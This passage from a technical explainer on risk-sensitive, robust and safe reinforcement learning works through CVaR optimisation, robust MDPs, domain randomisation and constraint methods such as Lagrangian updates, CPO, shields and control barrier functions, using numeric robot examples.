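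Adding the running total to the state fixes this, as with the "stock" in the previous section. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) credits this method to a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott. The method uses the formula for CVaR with the threshold b. If b is fixed, maximising CVaR amounts to minimising the average shortfall below b, which is an ordinary risk-neutral problem.

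With b = 30, a robot that has earned 0 by noon should gamble, because it would then fall 15 points short on average, compared with 20 if it took the safe job. A robot that has earned 20 should take the safe job, which leaves no shortfall, while gambling would leave it 5 points short on average. With these choices, the average shortfall over both mornings is 7.5, so the CVaR is 30 − 7.5/0.5 = 15, as in the table. The algorithm then repeats the calculation for other values of b and keeps the best result.

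*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) proves that the current state and the running total are all the agent needs for a broad class of static risk measures that includes CVaR. Including the running total makes the problem larger. Because the total can take any value in a range, a program has to divide the range into small intervals or use a neural network.

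### A popular shortcut that fails for CVaR

In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the risk level instead of the running total, which is convenient because the level always lies between 0 and 1. The worst half of all runs need not contain half of the runs from each state, so the method considers every way of dividing this tail among the possible next states. It computes the CVaR within each state at the corresponding level, then takes the lowest weighted sum across all divisions. Many later papers adopted the method.

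Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, show that this is correct for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail when an algorithm uses it to find the best one. In their counterexample, a run is equally likely to start in state 1 or state 2. State 2 always pays 10. In state 1 the agent can take 0 for certain or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 60% and −50 with probability 40%. The objective is CVaR at 50%. This table gives the weighted sum for three ways of dividing the tail:

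| Share of the tail from state 1 | 40% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −14 | 4 | 40 |
| Take 0 for certain | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 6 | 4 | 40 |

The CVaR of each action is the lowest figure in its row (other shares give nothing lower), so gambling scores −14 and taking 0 scores 0, which is the true optimum. The shortcut picks the better action separately for each division of the tail, then takes the lowest of the resulting figures, which is 4. No policy can achieve 4, because an agent has to commit to one way of acting before knowing which runs will make up the tail. A finer grid of risk levels does not remove the error.

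For VaR, a similar decomposition is exact. It takes the division of the tail that gives the highest value, whereas the CVaR decomposition takes the one that gives the lowest. The algorithm therefore maximises over both divisions and actions, and the order of the two maximisations does not matter. This makes VaR easier to optimise in this way than CVaR, even though VaR is not coherent.

Hau and colleagues prove that the error can occur, but they do not show that it is large in typical applications. Still, an operator who chose CVaR to guard against disaster could end up with an inferior policy and overestimate its safety. Methods that track the running total do not have this problem.

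### Learning from the worst runs

A CVaR policy gradient works directly on the agent's policy. One update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy N times and record the returns.
2. Find the threshold b below which the worst fraction α of the returns lie.
3. Discard the other runs, and give each remaining run the weight (G − b) / (αN), which is negative or zero.
4. Adjust the policy so that the actions in these runs become less likely, in proportion to the size of the weights.

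Suppose α is 10%, N is 20, b is 20, and the two worst runs returned −40 and 10. Their weights are −60/2 = −30 and −10/2 = −5. The update therefore pushes the policy away from the actions in the worst run six times as strongly as from those in the second-worst run.

The other 18 runs contribute only to the estimate of b. At α = 1%, a batch of 1,000 runs has only 10 informative runs, and the designer would need 100,000 runs to get 1,000 informative ones. Even these may not include the events that matter most. If a catastrophe happens once in 10,000 runs, about 90% of 1,000-run batches will contain none.

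The method also discards every successful run. For example, an agent in a maze might earn 100 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise, and reach the exit in 300 out of 1,000 runs. At α = 10%, the 100 worst runs all return 0, so b is 0 and every weight is 0. The agent learns nothing, even though it solved the maze 300 times. Greenberg and colleagues named this problem "blindness to success" in 2022. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) applies the term to the CVaR objective itself, because that objective ignores potential gains.

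Greenberg and colleagues' fix is to start training with a large α and reduce it gradually, so that the agent learns to succeed before it learns to be careful. Return capping, which Mead and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps all the runs but treats any return above a cap as equal to the cap. This follows from the formula for CVaR, since b − E[(b − G)₊] is the average return with a cap at b. In the maze, a cap of 50 makes each success worth 50 and each failure 0, so the agent can learn from the difference. The cap is hard to choose because it should equal the threshold b of the best policy, which is unknown at the start. A cap that is too high turns the objective back into the mean. Muni and colleagues describe capping as a heuristic.

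A third option is to change the objective. Moghimi and Ku use spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the return's quantiles in which a better outcome never gets more weight than a worse one. CVaR is a spectral risk measure that gives no weight to outcomes above its threshold. A mixture of the mean and CVaR gives every outcome some weight, so the successful runs in the maze contribute to the objective again.

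Muni and colleagues address a related problem in algorithms that track the running total. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent receives no reward until the end of the run, when it gets a penalty equal to its final shortfall and has to work out which actions were responsible. Reward redistribution gives the agent a reward at each step equal to the amount by which it reduces the shortfall. With b = 30 and original rewards of 10, 5 and 20, the shortfall goes from 30 to 20, 15 and 0, so the agent receives 10, 5 and 15. The redistributed rewards always add up to 30 minus the final shortfall, so the best policy stays the same.

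Redistribution also lets an algorithm learn more from the same data. The next running total depends only on the current one and the reward, so the algorithm can use each observed step to update its estimates for every possible running total. One training run then yields policies for all levels of α.

Muni and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that loses 1 point for each move and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slips in an unintended direction. They trained it ten times with different random seeds and ran each policy 10,000 times. At low levels of α, the robot achieved a higher CVaR than a risk-neutral one and entered fewer craters, mostly by taking a longer route. The paper plots the results as curves but gives no headline figure for the gain. The experiment used one small map and compared the method only with a risk-neutral policy, so it does not show how much faster the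 denser rewards make learning, or whether the method works with neural networks.

### A distributional critic with a risk measure on top

A more common approach builds on the distributional agents of the previous section. An agent's critic estimates how good each action is, and a distributional critic estimates a whole distribution of returns. Moghimi and Ku describe a version that represents this distribution by quantiles.

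After each step, the agent adds the reward to the discounted quantiles of the next state and action, which gives a set of target returns. It then shifts each quantile of the current state and action until the right share of targets lies below it, for example 5% for the 5% quantile. To act cautiously, the agent ranks actions by the average of their lowest quantiles instead of the average of all their quantiles. With ten quantiles and α = 20%, an action whose two lowest quantiles are −30 and 10 scores −10, and one whose two lowest are 5 and 8 scores 6.5. The agent picks the second action even if its mean is lower.

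This is easy to add to existing software, and the critic learns from every step, not just from the worst runs. But Moghimi and Ku, citing Lim and Malik (2022), warn that the resulting policy may be optimal for neither static nor dynamic risk. It fails for static risk in the example of the robot with the good or bad morning. At noon, the critic estimates only the afternoon's return and ranks the safe job above the gamble after either morning, so the robot achieves a CVaR of 10 when 15 is possible. The method does not optimise dynamic risk either, because the critic passes ordinary returns back from later steps without applying the risk measure to them.

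Moghimi and Ku's own method alternates between improving the policy for a fixed risk function and updating that function using the learned distribution of returns. The risk function plays the role of the shortfall below b. They report that the method consistently outperforms existing risk-sensitive methods, including in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded data.

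### How much data is enough

Two papers from 2026 derive how many samples guarantee a nearly optimal policy. Both assume a simulator that can sample a next state for any state and action, and rewards or costs between 0 and 1 per step. In the table, ε is the permitted error, T is the number of steps in a run, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

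| Objective | Samples that are enough | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, evaluating a given policy | T² / (α²ε²) for each state, action and step | Chávez and Li |
| Static CVaR, finding the best policy | T³ / (α²ε²) for each state, action and step | Chávez and Li |
| Dynamic CVaR, finding the best policy | SA / (α²ε²(1 − γ)⁶) in total | Mortensen and Talebi |
| Dynamic entropic risk, finding the best policy | SA × (exp(β/(1 − γ)) − 1)² / (βε²(1 − γ)⁵) in total | Mortensen and Talebi |
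| Worst possible outcome | No number is enough | Mortensen and Talebi |

For static CVaR, halving the permitted error requires four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the runs requires eight times as many for each state, action and step. Reducing α from 100%, the risk-neutral case, to 1% multiplies the requirement by 10,000, rather than the factor of 100 estimated by counting informative runs. Part of this gap may come from the method of proof, since these sample sizes are guaranteed to be enough but are not always necessary. For dynamic CVaR, however, Mortensen and Talebi also derive a minimum for the hardest problems, SA / (α²ε²(1 − γ)²), which grows at the same rate, 1/α². Earlier work had established a minimum that grows only with 1/α.

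Learning with entropic risk can require far more samples. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the squared factor in the formula is about 485 million. Mortensen and Talebi cite earlier work showing that the minimum number of samples also grows exponentially, so better algorithms are unlikely to remove the problem.

To see why the last row of the table holds, suppose one action always succeeds and another fails once in a million attempts. Their worst outcomes are different, but a few thousand samples of each will almost certainly look identical. However many samples the agent collects, a failure could be too rare to appear in them.

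### Outcomes to which the model gives no probability

CVaR is easier to learn than the worst outcome because it limits how much a rare event can count. Hau and colleagues write CVaR as a worst-case average, the lowest obtainable by changing the probabilities of the outcomes when none may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 10%, an outcome with a probability of 1% can count as if its probability were up to 10%, but an outcome with a probability of zero still has no effect. Such outcomes don't affect variance penalties, entropic risk or VaR either, because these measures also depend only on the nominal distribution.

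This is why policy B had the better CVaR, even though half of its runs return −50 in the shifted model. B's CVaR equals its lowest nominal return, 40, at every level of 10% or below, so lowering the level further to be more risk-averse doesn't change its score.

Suppose the designer suspects that policy B could return −50 and assigns this outcome a probability of 1%, taken from the probability of 40. Policy B's CVaR at 10% drops only to (0.01 × (−50) + 0.09 × 40) / 0.10 = 31, still the highest of the four policies. At α = 1%, policy B scores −50 and the operator switches to policy C, which scores 20. Lowering α changes the decision only if the designer has included the −50 outcome in the model.

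## Robust reinforcement learning

A risk measure cannot guard against outcomes that the model leaves out. Robust reinforcement learning tries to do so by optimizing for the worst model in an uncertainty set. In the earlier example, the operator compared four policies under two models. Real problems have far too many of both to compare this way, so algorithms use a robust version of the Bellman equation.

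### The robust Bellman equation

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst case for each action before choosing the best one:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over P in U of ( r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ) ]

We can read this as a game in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary adversary then picks the transition probabilities in U that give that action the lowest value.

This example uses the can-collecting robot again, with new numbers and γ = 0.9. When its battery is high, the robot can wait for cans, which earns 1 point and uses no charge, or search, which earns 2 points. After a search, the battery stays high with probability p and otherwise becomes low. When the battery is low, the robot has to recharge, which loses it 4 points and returns the battery to high. The engineers' best guess for p is 0.8, but they think it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

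Suppose the current estimates are 10 for a high battery and 5 for a low one. One robust update goes as follows:

1. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, whatever p is.
2. Searching is worth 2 + 0.9 × (10p + 5(1 − p)) = 6.5 + 4.5p. The adversary picks p = 0.5, which gives 8.75.
3. Waiting is better, so the new value of a high battery is 10.
4. The new value of a low battery is −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5.

Neither value has changed, so 10 and 5 solve the robust equation and the robot should wait. With p fixed at 0.8, the same update would give searching a value of 10.1, so the robot would search. Repeating the ordinary update until the values stop changing gives a high battery a value of 10.85.

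If the engineers' guess is right, the robust robot gives up 0.85 points, or about 8%, in exchange for robustness. But if p is really 0.5, a high battery has a value of only 1.38 for a robot that searches, while its value for one that waits is still 10.

### Why the adversary chooses separately in each state

The update works because the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for one state without affecting its options in any other. Sets with this property are called rectangular, by analogy with a rectangle, where any allowed width goes with any allowed height. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) explains that rectangularity lets the adversary choose separately in each state, as an ordinary agent does. Finding the worst model for a fixed policy therefore becomes an ordinary MDP with the adversary as the agent. Papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and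 El Ghaoui in 2005 helped establish the field.

Rectangularity has two versions. In the first, the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, as in the equation above. In the second, it chooses separately for each state but has to use one model for all the actions there. Suppose one of two corridors leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the robot doesn't know which. In the first version, the adversary can make both corridors empty, so the robot can't guarantee itself any reward. In the second, one corridor must hold the reward, so a robot that tosses a coin gets 0.5 on average, whichever corridor that is.

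The best robust policy may thus have to be randomized, which is never necessary in an ordinary discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions. Grand-Clément points out that such a policy could be hard to explain to practitioners in healthcare, where the actions are treatments.

Rectangularity can also make policies far too cautious. Suppose a robot spends the morning in an office's north wing and the afternoon in its south wing. One crate of cans, worth 10 points, will be in the north wing with probability p and in the south wing with probability 1 − p. Searching both wings earns 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 points on average, whatever p is, while waiting earns 2 points per half-day, or 4 in total. A rectangular adversary can set p to 0 in the morning and 1 in the afternoon, so searching appears to earn nothing. The robot therefore waits and earns 4 points, although searching would earn 10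 on average under every model that could be true.

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Grand-Clément's proof uses a map of towns. A traveller earns a point on each visit to the home town, so the adversary tries to delay every return. The uncertainty set requires the probabilities of arriving at each town to add up to 1, as well as the probabilities of leaving it, so the adversary cannot treat the towns separately. The traveller's total reward falls to a certain minimum only if some route visits every town exactly once before coming home, and deciding whether such a route exists is a classic hard problem.

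Wiesemann and colleagues proved in 2013 that the best policy may also need memory. Suppose the robot in the corridor example keeps returning to the same two corridors. With γ = 0.9, tossing a coin each time earns 2.37 points in total. A robot that remembers where its first choice led can choose correctly from then on and earns 4.29. The uncertainty set here is rectangular but contains only two models. If it also contained every mixture of them, the adversary could make each corridor succeed half the time, and the robot would have nothing to learn from its first choice. Grand-Clément proves that a memoryless policy is optimal when the set is rectangular and closed and includes all such mixtures.

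### Choosing the set

The simplest uncertainty set gives each unknown parameter an interval. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for robust methods, does this for simulated robots. For example, the friction under a hopping robot can range from 0.1 to 3.0, with a nominal value of 1.0.

A second approach uses a ball around the estimated probabilities, meaning the set of all distributions within a given distance of them. Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 5 and −20 with estimated probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, for an average of 7.75. If the adversary can move up to 10 percentage points of probability, it moves them from the best state to the worst, and the average drops to 4.75. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in its usual form, the ball excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with an estimated probability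 of zero. Such a ball would therefore have missed policy B's return of −50 in the shifted model.

A third approach sets the size of the ball or interval from data. Suppose the can-collecting robot has searched 100 times and its battery stayed high 80 times. An approximate 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.72 to 0.88. Searching beats waiting only if p is above 0.778, so the robust robot waits. After 2,500 searches with the same success rate, the interval runs from 0.784 to 0.816, and the robot searches.

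If a confidence set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, there is at least a 95% chance that the policy's true expected return is no lower than the worst case calculated over that set. The set must contain the whole model, so if 1,000 probabilities are estimated separately, all their intervals must hold at once with 95% confidence. This makes each interval about twice as wide as a 95% interval for a single probability.

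The next table shows how the robot's choice changes with the width of the interval. The last three columns give the actual value of a high battery for three possible values of p.

| Interval for p | Choice | Worst case in the set | If p = 0.7 | If p = 0.8 | If p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | Search | 10.85 | 7.24 | 10.85 | 15.05 |
| 0.79 to 0.81 | Search | 10.46 | 7.24 | 10.85 | 15.05 |
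| 0.7 to 0.9 | Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the set is too small, its guarantee can be false. In the second row, the guaranteed minimum is 10.46, but the robot gets 7.24 if p is 0.7. A set that is too large makes the robot give up a safe gain, which is about 5 points if p is 0.9.

Very large sets can also include models in which no policy does well. The method in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) struggled with a four-legged robot called Ant. The paper suggests this was because the set allowed mass and friction to be almost zero, which makes the robot move chaotically and the search for the worst case very noisy.

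### Whether robustness needs more data

The shape of the uncertainty set determines whether preparing for many models takes more data than preparing for one.

Suppose that rewards are never negative and that the adversary can divert 10% of the probability at every step to a crash, which ends the run and is worth 0. The robust value of an action is then

r(s, a) + γ × 0.9 × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

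where P now stands for the estimated probabilities. This is an ordinary problem with a lower discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the new factor is 0.891, so errors in the estimates build up over about 9 steps instead of 100. The robust agent needs less data for the same precision because the assumed crash makes the distant future matter less.

Other uncertainty sets magnify rare events. For an action with two outcomes, a ball based on the chi-squared distance lets the adversary raise a probability p by up to √(ρp(1 − p)), where ρ is the size of the ball. With ρ = 1, the adversary can raise the probability of an accident from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. An agent that has tried the action 1,000 times has probably never seen this accident, so it estimates the probability as zero, which the adversary cannot raise. An ordinary agent's estimate is then wrong by 0.01 percentage points, but the robust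 agent's worst-case probability is wrong by about 1 percentage point, so the robust agent needs far more data to get the worst case right.

Zouitine and colleagues note that much theoretical work has studied how many samples robust methods need, but that the methods in this literature generally do not scale to complex tasks.

### Training against an adversary

With a neural network, an algorithm can't compute the exact minimum for every state. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second network to look for it. With a simulated hopping robot, for example, the adversary pushes on the robot's foot. Training alternates between two steps:

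1. Keep the adversary fixed and train the robot to increase its return while the adversary pushes.
2. Keep the robot fixed and train the adversary to lower the robot's return, with a limit on how hard it can push.

The limit on the force defines the uncertainty set. The robot practices mostly on its current weaknesses, which is an advantage over random pushes. However, training can get stuck where no small change improves either network, even though the policy isn't robust. The robot may also learn to resist only the attacks this adversary finds, much as the defended Go programs did. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) addresses this by training the agent against several adversaries.

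In M2TD3, a later method by Tanabe and colleagues (2022), the adversary chooses physical parameters such as mass and friction. A critic estimates the return for each choice. The adversary uses these estimates to make conditions worse, and the agent uses them to respond.

### Domain randomisation trains for the average

Domain randomisation is simpler. At the start of each run, the simulator draws new physical parameters at random, and an ordinary algorithm learns from all the runs. The objective is

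maximise the average, over models P drawn at random from U, of E_P[G]

Engineers often describe the result as robust, but domain randomisation maximises average return across the training models rather than worst-case return. In the earlier example, if training uses the nominal and shifted models equally often, policy A averages (90 + 50) / 2 = 70 and policy C averages (65 + 60) / 2 = 62.5. Policy A is therefore optimal under domain randomisation, while C is optimal under the robust objective. Policy C would be optimal under domain randomisation only if the shifted model made up more than about 71% of the runs.

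*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* warns that a policy that does well on average may have worse performance under some parameters in exchange for better performance under others. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) considers it acceptable to rely on average performance where engineers can check that it carries over to the real environment. Relying on it may be unacceptable where safety or regulation requires good performance in rare conditions, which have little weight in the average.

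### How the methods compare

Zouitine and colleagues tested both approaches on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain physical parameters. They trained every method ten times, for five million steps each, and tested it on a grid of parameter values. The scores in the table are scaled so that TD3, a standard algorithm trained only on the nominal model, scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. The two columns are scaled separately.

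| Method | Conditions during training | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nominal model only | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | Random parameters | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | Adversary chooses the parameters | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | Adversary applies forces | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | Adversary disturbs the agent's actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

As expected from their objectives, M2TD3 improved the worst case about twice as much as domain randomisation did, while domain randomisation improved the average by two-thirds more than M2TD3. RARL did worse than domain randomisation on both measures, and its average was lower than that of ordinary training. This may be because its adversary applies forces to the robot, while the test changed masses and friction. The ranking is uncertain because results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 1 in the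 worst-case scores of both M2TD3 and domain randomisation.

Newer methods may reduce the trade-off. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method, which adapts a generative model of the environment, achieved higher returns than domain randomisation and M2TD3 under changed physics in every environment tested.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison in *RobustRLlib*, testing 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 changes to the test conditions. On a scale of roughly 0 to 100, the robust methods led by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest changes but only 5.1 under the most severe, and both groups got worse as the changes grew. Some of this lead comes from stronger underlying algorithms. RARL and domain randomisation together gained 6.6 points over the same algorithms without the robust training. Methods that learn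 from recorded data generally gained less.

A version of domain randomisation performed best under changed physics and delayed actions, even though it varied the physics of the walking and running robots by only 10% in training. A method that trains against false sensor readings did best when Chen and colleagues disturbed the robot's observations or actions. When they combined several kinds of change, the strongest methods fell below half their nominal scores. These results are averages over conditions, which favour domain randomisation more than worst-case scores would.

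In a separate test with a robot arm that opens a drawer, a policy trained with domain randomisation performed as well as the best method in the comparison, but none of its runs stayed within the limit on joint strain. The other method, which also penalised uncertain safety costs, stayed within the limit in 84% of runs.

Randomising more widely doesn't reliably help either. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared training without randomisation to training with four increasingly wide ranges. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, a narrow range worked well for all three algorithms. On several other combinations of task and algorithm, a wider range made performance worse. A wider range covers more conditions but makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice for each condition.

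### Less cautious sets

Robust methods are often criticised as too cautious. The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning (2022)* attributes this caution to worst-case optimisation ignoring how likely the different models are.

One reply is to shrink the set as data come in, as the can-collecting robot did after 2,500 searches. This works only if the agent or its engineers can keep collecting relevant data. A robot that always waits learns nothing more about p, so someone has to decide to accept the risk of some searches.

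Another reply is to give up rectangularity where the unknowns are clearly related. Grand-Clément lists several non-rectangular sets, including "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", which limits how often the adversary can depart from the nominal model. In the office with two wings, suppose the nominal value of p is 0.5 and the adversary can change it in only one wing. Searching then earns at least 5 points and waiting earns 4, so the robot searches. A set that used the same p in both wings would guarantee the full 10. However, non-rectangular sets can bring back the computational problems that rectangularity avoids, so each type needs its own algorithm.

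The survey also describes distributionally robust optimisation, which uses partial knowledge of how likely each model is. The adversary picks the worst distribution over models from a permitted set, rather than the single worst model. In the example of the four policies, suppose the operator is sure only that the shifted model's probability is at most 40%. Policy A's lowest average is then 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, against 63 for policy C, so the operator deploys A. If the limit is 80%, the lowest averages are 58 for A and 61 for C, so the operator deploys C.

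## Safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning puts a separate limit on the cost, C, of harms that the return leaves out. Preparing for the worst model does not prevent these harms. How much the limit protects people depends on how strong it is and when it applies.

### Three strengths of limit

A designer can limit the cost on average, with high probability or in every run:

- On average: E[C] ≤ d
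- With high probability: P(C > d) ≤ δ
- Never: C ≤ d in every run, or no single step may break a rule

Suppose C is the number of seconds a robot spends in a closed corridor each day, d is 25 and δ is 5%.

| Seconds in the corridor | Average | Chance of exceeding 25 | Limits it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 every day | 20 | 0% | All three |
| 0 on 90% of days, 200 on 10% | 20 | 10% | Average only |
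| 0 on 98% of days, 2,000 on 2% | 40 | 2% | Probability only |

The last two rows show that meeting the limit on the average does not ensure meeting the limit on the probability, or vice versa. An average limit still restricts bad days a little. Since the cost is never negative, an average of 25 seconds means that at most half of all days can reach 50 seconds and at most a tenth can reach 250.

Most methods that researchers call safe limit only the average, despite Hosni and Asuai's claim of hard guarantees. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most widely adopted approach. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) also gives formulas for limits on probabilities and on single steps, but these are less common in experiments.

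### Safety during learning and afterwards

A safety limit can apply to the final policy or to every policy the agent tries during training. The definition of safe reinforcement learning that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt covers safety during "learning and/or deployment", so a method can qualify as safe even if it breaks its limit throughout training.

Unsafe actions during training are harmless in a simulator. But Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected researchers to move training into the real world because interactions with people are hard to simulate. A robot that learns among people can injure someone long before training ends.

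Safety during learning is difficult because an agent without prior knowledge has to enter a dangerous state to learn that it is dangerous. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start from a policy that is safe but mediocre. Their agent adds small random changes to this policy's actions and returns to the original policy when it reaches an unfamiliar state. A helicopter controller that made no random changes would never crash, but it would never improve. With larger changes, it would find better behaviour faster but crash more often.

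### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. The price per unit of cost is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, but never let λ go below zero: new λ = max(0, λ + η × (cost − d)), where η sets the speed of adjustment.
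3. Train the policy for a while at the new price.

Suppose a robot earns 2 extra points each time it takes a shortcut through the closed corridor. Each shortcut has a cost of 1, the limit on total cost is 20 a day, and η is 0.04. In each round of training, the robot learns to take 10 more shortcuts a day if λ is below 2 and 10 fewer if λ is above 2.

| Round | Shortcuts per day | λ after the update | What the robot learns next |
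|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | Take more |
| 2 | 30 | 0.4 | Take more |
| 3 | 40 | 1.2 | Take more |
| 4 | 50 | 2.4 | Take fewer |
| 5 | 40 | 3.2 | Take fewer |
| 6 | 30 | 3.6 | Take fewer |
| 7 | 20 | 3.6 | Take fewer |
| 8 | 10 | 3.2 | Take fewer |
| 9 | 0 | 2.4 | Stay at 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.6 | Take more |

The robot is back at the limit in round 7, but λ is still high because of the earlier violations, so it keeps cutting back on shortcuts. By round 10, λ has dropped too low and the shortcuts return. From round 14 onwards, the robot swings between 0 and 40 shortcuts indefinitely. Its average over a full cycle is exactly 20, but if an engineer stops training at the wrong moment, the robot will take 40.

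*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports similar behaviour in the simulated robot Ant. The robot earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower region. It roughly met its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. It then suddenly exceeded its limit because λ could not rise fast enough. Starting with λ at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limits but could cut its reward substantially. Achiam and colleagues point out that the method guarantees a policy within the limit only once training has converged.

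A common remedy is the PID controller from engineering, which responds to the current error, its rate of change and the accumulated error. In the example, suppose the penalty also includes 0.05 for each shortcut above the limit. In round 3 the penalty is then 1.2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.2, so the robot turns back at 40 shortcuts instead of 50. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Gymnasium* that a PID version spent less of its training far above the limit than the plain method did.

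### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to stay close to the limit throughout training. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate how small changes to it would affect reward and cost.
2. Among policies close to the current one, find the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit.
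3. Shorten the step if the collected data suggest that the new policy would break the limit.
4. If no nearby policy meets the limit, ignore the reward and take a step that lowers the cost.

CPO calculates a new multiplier for each update, so past violations do not keep the price high as they do in the Lagrangian method. In theory, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

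Here δ is the permitted distance between the old and new policies (not the probability δ used above), and ε is the largest expected extra cost of the new policy's action in any one state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 140, so with a limit of 25, the discounted cost is only guaranteed to be at most about 165. The formula also holds only if CPO solves its update exactly, which it can't do with a neural network and a finite sample.

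In Achiam and colleagues' own experiments, CPO did far better than this worst case. It kept the cost close to the limit on every task, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. Achiam and colleagues also recommend a safety margin, which they create by adding to the cost the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

### Shields built from a formal model

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. To build one, engineers need a model that lists every possible outcome of each action, though not the probabilities. They then work backwards from the states that break the rule:

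1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are no new states to mark.
4. During operation, allow an action only if none of its possible outcomes is marked, and otherwise replace it with an action that passes this test.

Suppose the can-collecting robot must never run flat away from its charger, and each move uses 1 or 2 units of charge. To be sure of getting back, the robot needs 2 units for every move between it and the charger. If it is two moves away with 7 units left, going one move further could leave it three moves away with 5 units, when it might need 6. The shield therefore sends it back towards the charger. The shield can do this from the first day of training because its check does not depend on what the agent has learned.

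The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model and the sensors. If the engineers wrongly assumed that every move uses exactly 1 unit, the shield would let the robot go further, since it would calculate that the robot would have 6 units left and need only 3. A faulty gauge can cause the same mistake even if the shield is correct. If the gauge shows 8 units when the battery holds 7, the shield calculates that at least 6 will remain after the next move, but there may be only 5.

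A shield also protects only against what its rule covers, so this one would not stop the robot from falling down the stairs.

### Control barrier functions and braking

Listing every outcome is impractical when position and speed vary continuously. A control barrier function instead uses equations of motion to calculate a safety margin. Consider a robot moving towards a wall at speed v, at a distance x, with a maximum braking rate a. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so its margin is

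h = x − v²/(2a)

The robot can still stop in time as long as h is at least zero. The controller lets this margin shrink by at most κh per second, where the designer chooses κ. A little calculus turns this into a limit on the acceleration u:

u ≤ a × (κh/v − 1)

Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s² and uses κ = 1. Its stopping distance is 1 metre. The table shows what happens if the agent's proposed action is to accelerate at 1 m/s².

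| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration | Acceleration applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

The controller does not intervene when the wall is far away, brakes the agent gently at 2 metres and applies full braking at 1 metre. Minimum following distances for cars are based on similar arithmetic.

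Errors in the equations undermine this guarantee too. On a wet floor where the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall even if it starts braking at a position that is safe according to h. The robot also moves 20 centimetres between readings if the controller takes ten readings a second. The designer therefore has to add a margin for delays and measurement errors.

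The next table compares what each method promises with what the designer has to supply.

| Method | Strength of limit | Protection during learning | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method | On average | None guaranteed | A way to measure the cost |
| CPO | On average | Approximate | A way to measure the cost, and a starting policy within the limit |
| Shield | Never, if the model and sensors are right | Yes | The rule, every possible outcome of each action, and a safe starting state |
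| Control barrier function | Never, if the model and sensors are right | Yes | Equations of motion, the limits of the brakes, and a safe starting state |

Stronger protection requires more knowledge of the system, but engineers often use reinforcement learning when they lack a good model. If they know how a robot brakes and what surrounds it, but little else about it, they can let it learn the task and use a barrier function only to prevent collisions.

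### How often methods miss their limits

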